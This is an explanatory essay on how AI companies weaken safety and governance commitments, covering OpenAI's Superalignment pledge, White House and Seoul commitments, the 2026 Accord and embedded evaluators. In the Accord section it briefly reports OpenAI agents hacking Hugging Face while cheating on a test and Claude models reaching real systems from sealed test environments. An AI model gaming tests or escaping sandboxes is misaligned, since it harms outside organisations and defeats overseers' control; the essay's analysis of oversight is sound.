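# How AI companies can weaken their governance commitments, and which obligations are hardest to enforce

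## What a governance commitment is and how it can be weakened

A governance commitment is a stated constraint on a company's own future conduct, whether or not a court would enforce it. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, among them OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have made many, including promises to test models before release, to spend computing power on safety research, to hold back a model that turns out to be too dangerous, and to keep a non-profit in charge. Some of these promises are in blog posts, others are in contracts or corporate charters, and a few are in signed agreements with state governments.

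These promises matter a lot because there is little else to rely on. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, from sentencing software in US courts to the EU's AI Act, and treats the leading labs' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that governs the most capable systems in practice. Rost also calls them the weakest institutional design of the six and says they are voluntary "because labs designed them that way". The ratings are one analyst's judgment, as Rost acknowledges.

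A governance commitment weakens when a change leaves the company less constrained than before. The change can be in the commitment's wording, how it is interpreted, who is party to it, or how it is carried out. Calling a commitment weakened does not imply that the change was unjustified.

### From pledge to statute

A public pledge, which is a statement a company makes to the public at large, is the weakest kind of commitment in law. In common-law countries, a promise generally becomes a contract only if the other side gives something in return, and people who read a pledge on a company's blog give nothing. Laws against deceiving customers or investors may still apply if the company lies, but a company that meant its pledge and later changed its mind has not necessarily lied.

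A safety framework is a company's published policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards. Most of its duties apply only after a trigger, which is a specified event or finding. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must secure it against theft before going further. Such duties are more precise than a typical pledge, and outsiders can check more of them. However, the company writes the framework, runs the tests, decides whether the results meet the trigger, and can revise the framework at short notice. Unless a statute attaches consequences to the framework, it has roughly the same legal force as a pledge.

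A court will enforce a contract if one of the parties asks it to, but the parties can also agree to change the contract. If two companies agree to delete a clause that protects the public, the public usually has no say.

A charter provision is a term in a corporation's founding document. Directors have to obey it, and changing it takes a formal procedure. In Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, this normally means a board resolution and a shareholder vote. A chief executive therefore can't easily remove the provision alone, but it offers less protection if shareholders want to remove it.

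Companies also make commitments in agreements with state officials, typically an attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state. OpenAI has two such agreements, with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They secured 20 concessions from the company when they let it take a new corporate form, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group. An attorney general has public enforcement powers, but may decide not to use them or may agree to softer terms later.

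A statute is the strongest of these instruments because the company cannot amend it and it can carry penalties the company never agreed to. This ranking reflects only legal force, and only roughly, because a narrow statute can leave a company freer than a detailed contract would.

### Who can go to court

Standing is the legal right to bring a particular complaint before a court. Even if the defendant did breach an obligation, a plaintiff in US federal court must show a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. State courts set their own rules, but they generally also require the plaintiff to have a personal stake.

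Fiduciary duty requires a person who manages someone else's affairs to act carefully and loyally in the other person's interest. Directors owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders. Courts give directors wide latitude in business decisions, so the duty rarely prevents them from making a costly safety promise. In an ordinary company, however, it gives outsiders no right to demand such a promise.

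The public benefit corporation (PBC), a form that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, changes this a little. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The founders can make that purpose as ambitious as they like, but under Delaware's PBC law, directors owe no duty to any person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over a failure to balance these interests (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less).

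Usually no one can sue to enforce a promise to "humanity". Contract law lets an outsider enforce a promise if the parties meant to give that outsider a right, but it is hard to argue that a company meant to give eight billion people the right to sue it. None of those people has an injury that sets them apart from the rest, either. Charity law partly solves this problem by letting the attorney general sue for the public, and a donor may be able to bring a narrower complaint about a gift. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how the person who can sue may differ from those the promise was meant to benefit. His lawyer told the jury that the defendants had broken commitments made "not just to Elon, but to the world", according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. But the plaintiff was Musk, who could point to about $38 million he had donated. He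 lost before the jury and said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

### What makes a promise bind

Economists argue that a promise binds a self-interested party only if breaking it would leave that party worse off than keeping it. A commitment is credible when others can see that this condition holds. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argues that being able to bind oneself in this way is a source of bargaining power, because others will act on a promise only if it is credible.

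The arithmetic is short. Let C be the cost of keeping the promise at the moment somebody tests it, p the chance that anyone detects a breach, and L the loss to the company if they do, in fines, customers or staff. A purely self-interested company keeps the promise when C is smaller than p × L. Suppose keeping it costs $200 million and exposure would cost $500 million. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure the expected loss is $50 million, and the company breaks its word. With an even chance the expected loss is $250 million, and it doesn't. Nothing about the promise or the penalty has changed between the two cases, only how well outsiders can see. (People also keep promises because they think they should, which the inequality leaves out.)

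C also changes over time. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in a 1977 paper on economic policy that the plan that looks best today can stop being the best choice later, even if nobody has learned anything new. A lab gives up almost nothing by promising a pause while the dangerous model is still hypothetical, but keeping the promise becomes a sacrifice once the model exists and a competitor has one too.

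The other half of the theory concerns gaps, because no contract foresees every case and writing one that did would be impractical. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that what matters in these gaps is who holds the residual right of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Two companies drafting a contract may split that right or give it to an arbitrator, but a company that makes a pledge or writes its own safety framework keeps all of it. Some of what looks like promise-breaking is therefore the company exercising that right.

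### Six forms of weakening

An imaginary lab, Larkspur, has promised that an outside auditor will test every new model before release. It could weaken that promise in six ways.

- *Reinterpretation* keeps the words and reads them so that they require less. Larkspur decides that a heavily retrained version of last year's model is not a "new" model.
- *Unilateral amendment* means rewriting the commitment by the company's own decision. Larkspur edits its policy so that the audit may take place up to 90 days after release.
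- *Renegotiation* is a change that the other party accepts. Larkspur had put the audit into a contract with its largest customer, and the customer gives up the clause in exchange for a discount.
- *Restructuring* changes the legal entity, ownership or control on which the commitment rests. Larkspur moves its model development into a new subsidiary that never promised anything.
- *Substitution* places a narrower document beside or in place of a broader one, so that the narrower one carries the legal weight. Larkspur signs a binding code that requires audits only for cyber risks, and from then on answers every question about audits by citing the code.
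- *Non-performance* leaves the commitment in place and does not carry it out. Larkspur never hires an auditor.

These forms of weakening differ greatly in how visible they are. An amendment leaves two versions of a document that anyone can compare, and a restructuring usually leaves filings. Non-performance and reinterpretation may leave no trace, because the published text does not change. The forms also combine, since a company that has not met a commitment has an obvious incentive to reinterpret it so that its conduct counts as compliance.

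### When a change is justified

Larkspur might have good reasons for some of this. Perhaps the audits turned out to measure nothing useful, or the only competent auditor went out of business. AI companies wrote many of their early promises without knowing what the systems would be like, which tests would work or which risks would come first. A company is not being more responsible by keeping a rule it has learned is wrong. A rigid rule can also do direct harm, for instance by delaying a model that defenders need to find security holes, or by keeping the few people who understand the tests busy running tests that are no longer informative.

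OpenAI has made this kind of argument about future industry rules. Its November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people and says those limits can evolve as confidence in safety techniques grows. OpenAI also expects that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

A company may have good reasons to revise a rule, but it is also the one judging whether those reasons are sufficient. It is most tempted to revise the rule when following it becomes a disadvantage, which is the situation the rule was written for. A sincere correction and a convenient retreat can therefore happen at the same time and come with the same public explanation.

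A few signs help distinguish a company that is correcting a mistake from one that is escaping a burden, though none is conclusive. A company that is correcting a mistake can usually say what it learned, and its reason for the change would still hold if the old rule had been easy to keep. It is also a good sign if the company makes the change well before the old rule would be triggered, or replaces the rule with something that does the same job. Changing a rule without announcing it is a bad sign, because a company that thinks a promise was a mistake risks little beyond embarrassment by announcing the change.

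### The Superalignment pledge

How much a commitment constrains a company in practice depends on who interprets it, who can change it, who can see a breach, who can punish one, and what the company gives up by keeping it. Part of this list is standard political theory. Rost, following Mark Bovens, divides accountability into information (someone can observe the conduct), debate (a competent body can demand a justification) and judgment (that body can impose consequences). The questions of who interprets a commitment, who can change it and what the company gives up by keeping it come from the economics of promises.

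OpenAI made a pledge in 2023 that is short enough to examine word by word. On 5 July the company announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's task was to work out within four years how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Compute, an AI lab's scarcest resource, is processing power, mostly time on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models.

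The body of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* gives the fuller version, which spreads the 20% "over the next four years" and assigns it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams" to contribute.

The base is the compute "secured to date", so the promise does not grow as the company buys more chips. The post does not specify whether "secured" includes chips on order. The period is vaguer. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. To see how much the difference matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI held 100 units of yearly capacity in July 2023 and that its capacity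 doubled every year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 base, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 base, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2% of the 2023 base for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |
| 20% of whatever the company has that year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous reading would commit OpenAI to fifteen times as much compute as the least generous ones. It ignores the words "secured to date", so it doesn't match what OpenAI wrote, but a casual reader would take it from the shorthand that followed. For example, AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

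The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, Leike resigned the same week, and on 17 May Fortune (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team. The company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Four days later Kahn published the accounts of half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It drew on the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed each quarter, and leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra GPU time between budgets. Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire chief executive Sam Altman and the staff revolt brought Altman back. One said the problem had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond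 to Kahn's request for comment.

Outsiders had no figures they could check for a breach. Employees knew about it, but those who left had to sign agreements that let OpenAI claw back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some said this was because they feared losing their equity. In the inequality, p was therefore low, partly because of these agreements.

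When Leike publicly complained that his team had been "struggling for compute", Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described an approach with more emphasis on testing the models then under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports the company's explanation that it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm instead of keeping them isolated. This could be a sound reason for reorganising, though Holmes still thought that critics had good reason for scepticism. The explanation also doesn't address the complaint about compute.

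In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if not, what the real percentage was. Their wording had already dropped the 2023 base for the percentage and broadened the commitment's purpose. OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) mentions no actual percentage in the reply. Altman then posted, as quoted by NDTV, that the company had committed at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

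That only partly matches what OpenAI promised. The 2023 post said that many teams would contribute, so the common complaint that OpenAI owed the Superalignment team the full 20% goes a little beyond the text. But the stated purpose was the alignment of superintelligence, and the post described this work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If "safety efforts across the entire company" includes those existing efforts, OpenAI could meet much of the commitment with work it was already doing. This is a fairly pure case of reinterpretation, and OpenAI needed nobody's consent for it because nobody else had a say in what the pledge meant.

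It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its pledge than the headlines suggested. The pledge covered the four years from July 2023 to July 2027. If it allowed OpenAI to leave most of its contribution until late in that period, the company could have given the work almost nothing by 2024 without breaking the literal promise. It is hard to believe that anyone at the company meant this when they wrote the post. But when a pledge sets no interim schedule, outsiders cannot say the company has broken it until the final deadline.

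No court was ever likely to hear the matter. The team's members had no contract for compute, the public had given nothing in return for the pledge, and the senators' letter was only a request. OpenAI did lose staff (Kahn counts at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months) and get some weeks of bad press.

Keeping the promise, by comparison, required OpenAI to give up a lot. GPUs used for alignment experiments were unavailable for training the next product, and the team had to win the argument for them again every quarter. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to do so, and after November 2023 he played no role in directing it. OpenAI has made large sacrifices for safety at other times. In August 2026 it introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to The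 Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. A month later it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which OpenAI says came "at a real competitive cost". Both decisions followed security failures in its own systems, whereas in 2024 the Superalignment team was asking for chips to prevent a problem that did not exist yet.

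## Pledges made to governments, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI made its Superalignment pledge to the public. Later the same month, in July 2023, it and six other companies made promises to the White House, and several companies made further promises to governments in 2024 and 2026. A government can repeatedly ask for evidence that a company is keeping its promise and threaten to legislate if none arrives, which readers of a blog post mostly can't do. But academics, journalists and campaigners have done most of the checking.

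### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The three-page document contains eight commitments, which the companies intended to follow until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

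The commitments never covered every model. The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded any model slightly weaker than the best on the market. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The commitments then covered new models from companies behind the frontier if they surpassed the company's previous best, but still excluded cheaper or smaller models from a company that already had a stronger one.

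Two years after the first signatures, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to establish whether the sixteen companies had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the document's own wording. One commitment concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. They turned this commitment into three questions: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

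Two authors then scored every company on every indicator, 480 judgments in all, using material the companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company's overall score is the share of the 30 available points that it received.

| Commitment | What the company promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attack its own models, with outside experts, to find dangerous abilities | 3 | 35% |
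| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | Protect unreleased weights from theft and leaks | 3 | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Provenance | Make AI-generated audio and images identifiable | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
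| Societal risk research | Support safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection | 4 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support beneficial uses of AI and public education | 3 | 35% |

The companies averaged 52% according to the published abstract by Wang and colleagues, or 53% according to the full text. OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed a year later than the first group. Weight security did worst, with an average of 17% and a score of zero for 11 of the 16 companies. (The full text is inconsistent here. One of its tables gives Palantir full marks on weight security, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero, while the prose lists Palantir among the zeros.)

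A company gets a point only if its own public documents show that it did what the indicator describes. The rubric excludes leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company controls its own score. A zero therefore means that no adequate public evidence was found. The company may still have kept the promise, so these numbers don't measure the share of promises kept.

On weight security, for example, Anthropic did not earn the point for limiting access to weights because its safety framework described tools for managing access but did not specifically apply them to the weights. It would be surprising if Anthropic let any employee copy them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have a decent reason to say little about how they guard their most valuable files, but think most could say more, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points.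 Some of the other signatories hardly develop models and may have had little to protect.

A zero for public reporting is more damning, because publication is what the companies promised. Two of the five points OpenAI lost were in this category, for not reporting its model's limitations or the uses it was suited to. Amazon lost one point here because it described its adversarial testing without giving the results. Unless the search missed a document, these companies failed to do something they had promised.

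The scores can also overstate how well a company kept its pledges. Anthropic received full marks for labelling audio and images because it made no models that produce them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

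The commitments were also worded too loosely to score reliably. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments themselves. A promise to work on "advancing privacy", for instance, doesn't specify what a company would have to do to satisfy it. Companies graded themselves more generously than the scorers did. Meta claimed that it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing something beyond what was already public.

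### Seoul adds a document and a date

The next pledges came from a series of international AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

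At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a pledge that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). An outsider can look for the framework on the company's website on the day it is due. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and the total later reached 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

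The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and describe how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below its threshold, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is far stronger than any in the 2023 document. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and, as with any safety framework, judges for itself whether it has stayed below them. The text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" as long as they publish their reasons. Several companies, including Anthropic, later rewrote their frameworks.

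The commitments are voluntary by their own terms, contain no sanction, and don't appoint anyone to read the frameworks. Before the Paris summit, which was the companies' deadline, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* argued that the summits' credibility depended on participants keeping their earlier promises, and asked for progress updates on the frameworks in particular. But France, the host, had rebranded the event as an AI Action Summit, as RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* recounts, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the rhetoric there as emphasising benefits over risks.

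### Is an "experimental" model a release?

The Seoul signatories had also promised to publish what their models could do and to be open about how they assessed the risks. AI companies usually publish this information in a model card, which summarises a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Less than two months after the Paris summit, Google's actions raised the question of how much the promise required. TIME, Fortune (2025) and a timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* together give the sequence of events in 2025.

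- *25 March:* Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", without a model card. Within days it opens the model to all its free users.
- *2 April:* A spokesperson says that Google tested the model before release and that documentation is "forthcoming".
- *3 April:* Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, explains that there is no safety report yet because the release is experimental.
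- *16 April:* Google publishes a model card. It is eight pages long, with a brief section on safety tests.
- *28 April:* Google adds 17 pages of detail. The tests showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.
- *29 August:* Sixty British parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Doshi argued that an experimental rollout lets a company release a model in a limited way, gather feedback and improve it, then publish the model card with the production launch. This has some merit, since a report on a model that is about to change may soon be out of date. But a rollout is hard to call limited when hundreds of millions of people can use the model. The parliamentarians wrote that the experimental label "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations" and asked the company to adopt a more common-sense definition of deployment.

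Google left its commitments unchanged but interpreted the word "release" so that its duty to report started later. This reinterpretation resembles Larkspur's decision that a retrained model isn't "new".

The case that Google broke the Seoul commitments is weaker than the letter suggests. The parliamentarians called the delay a "failure to honour" the commitments and "a troubling breach of trust" (Fortune, 2025). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The text requires companies to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. It also requires public transparency but sets no deadline for it. PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, therefore accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the risk assessment clause.

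The group has a better case on paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. The April document mentioned external testers without naming them, and Google would not confirm whether any government body was among them until August, when it told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) after releasing it. Testing after release doesn't clearly break the commitments, under which companies are to consider governments' results only "as appropriate". Refusing to say whether a government had tested the model is much harder to reconcile with paragraph VIII. Even so, Google could argue that it eventually gave the explanation and that the commitments set no deadline for it.

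Like Google, OpenAI published late. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and took 22 days to publish a safety report, the same time Google took to publish its first model card.

### xAI misses its own date

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. It put one out in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but marked it as a draft and said that a revised version would follow within three months. That date passed in May. xAI published the finished framework in August, after it had already released its new flagship model, Grok 4, in July. At the end of August, TIME noted that there was still no safety report for Grok 4.

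The Seoul commitment calls for a published framework and doesn't require a final one, so xAI could say that its draft met the deadline. But if a draft is enough, a company can meet the deadline with a document it doesn't yet treat as binding.

The missed May date was a clear case of non-performance, and outsiders could see it the next morning because xAI had named both a document and a date. With OpenAI's Superalignment pledge, by contrast, it took anonymous sources to establish how little compute the team had received. In the earlier inequality, p was close to 1 for xAI, but L was missing because no regulator could fine the company for being late. xAI launched its next model without the finished framework.

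### The White House Accord of 2026

By September 2026 the companies had a more urgent reason to make promises. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had accessed other organisations' real systems from test environments that were supposed to be sealed.

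On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, empower an internal team to check whether the monitoring works, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

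The Accord creates no new legal requirement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary, and the Accord's text leaves open whether the government should later "codify these steps into laws or regulations". A summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), places the Accord within a light regulatory approach that the president has described as "self-policing".

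The Accord improves on the 2023 document in one respect, by giving particular people inside each company the job of checking. A safety team that finds a failure at least has a board committee to report it to. But none of the four clauses sets a date or requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The Accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to work out standards among themselves.

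Nobody agrees on what a competent audit of an AI company looks like. Evaluators and AI companies told NPR that current tests are far from enough to ensure that models behave as people intend (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. A company could therefore hire an auditor and pass the audit without showing much. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. This is a fair question, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

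### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, two weeks before the Accord, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had made a more demanding promise to place independent evaluators inside the company, in an essay that called on the industry to slow down. Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

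The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this alongside an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a lab from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

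On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had started working at the company with laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says their access is roughly equal to that of the company's own risk-assessment staff. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Organisations in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

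OpenAI took a month longer. On 22 September it published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, which included giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four AI research organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

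Apollo has published its terms in some detail, so they can stand beside METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk to pre-approved staff. If anyone else makes contact, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
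| Company's control over publication | No veto. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Using what staff say | No special rule reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own independent evidence |
| Protesting | METR can say publicly that redactions go too far | Apollo can explain how redactions, or a refusal to confirm, limit its conclusions |

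The other three have different jobs at OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment. He still considers all four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI brought them in without being forced to.

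He also concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise, which seems right. Whatever "employee-like" means exactly, employees can normally talk to colleagues without prior approval and read the company's internal messages. In an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal messaging system, Slack, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. Anthropic also withholds some things from METR, including customer data and details of model architecture, but it offered a clearer standard by comparing METR's access to that of a specific internal team.

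OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI may well be sincere, since it is reasonable to limit outsiders' access at the start of a pilot, especially given the company's recent security record. But Altman gave no date for full access, so OpenAI can always say that the promise is still in progress, as it could with the Superalignment pledge.

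ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's announcement as saying that the assessments "support our commitments under the White House Accord". Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. The Accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, and the November programme plausibly satisfies that. This is close to substitution, because OpenAI now measures itself against the narrower of its two promises. Neither promise has legal force, so the choice between them affects only which one the public remembers.

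By early December 2026, both companies had let evaluators in, but most of the work was still to come. If Apollo's and Transluce's pilots began when OpenAI announced them, Transluce's will end around the turn of the year and Apollo's in March 2027. The evaluators have signed contracts, which Altman's audience never had, so they could in principle object if OpenAI withdrew the access it had agreed to. But a small organisation that sues an AI company may find other companies reluctant to give it access.

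### Why a lapse can go unnoticed

The promises that outsiders managed to test were specific about what the company would deliver. When a company names a document and a date, as xAI did, journalists can report a missed deadline. A promise to "empower" safety teams, as the 2023 signatories made, has no date on which it is broken. The team can shrink or lose influence gradually while the company continues to say, perhaps truthfully, that it has one. Google described its model card as "forthcoming" without giving a date, so on 2 April everybody knew it was missing but nobody could say that it was overdue.

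Someone also has to check whether companies keep their pledges. PauseAI and the parliamentarians had no official role in the Seoul commitments, and volunteers can't check every company. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that he was worried about apparent violations by other companies too, but that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind, its AI lab, is based in London. A company's chance of getting caught therefore depends partly on where its offices are. Governments are the obvious choice to do the checking, but their policies and ministers change. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle promised to make the leading developers disclose their safety tests, according to TIME. By February 2025, when Kyle was the responsible minister, the UK had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

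Wang and colleagues propose that each company publish a report six months after making a pledge, describing what it has done about each item. This would take little effort, and Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its commitments to its actions. The report would still be the company's own account, and a company can publish a weak version of a promised document, as Google did with its eight-page model card. But the report would let outsiders distinguish a company that had done nothing from one that had acted without disclosing it, which the 2023 commitments never did.

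The Accord contains no such requirement. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not have to tell the public whether they had hired an auditor by December, or how good that auditor is. The government's next obvious chance to ask is a report on AI's risks and opportunities from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. The report is due within 120 days, so around the start of February 2027, but Crowell & Moring's description of the group's task does not include checking whether the six companies have kept the Accord.

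## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the dropped promise to pause

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), one of the first safety frameworks. It included a more detailed promise than the Seoul one to hold back models the company could not make safe enough. The RSP required Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, until the company removed that rule in February 2026. Anthropic still delayed its own training and releases later that year.

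### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic listed capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. For each one, it specified the safeguards it would need before going further. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The models of 2023 needed only ASL-2. A model that could substantially help with a catastrophic attack needed ASL-3, which meant better protection against theft of its weights and stronger barriers to misuse.

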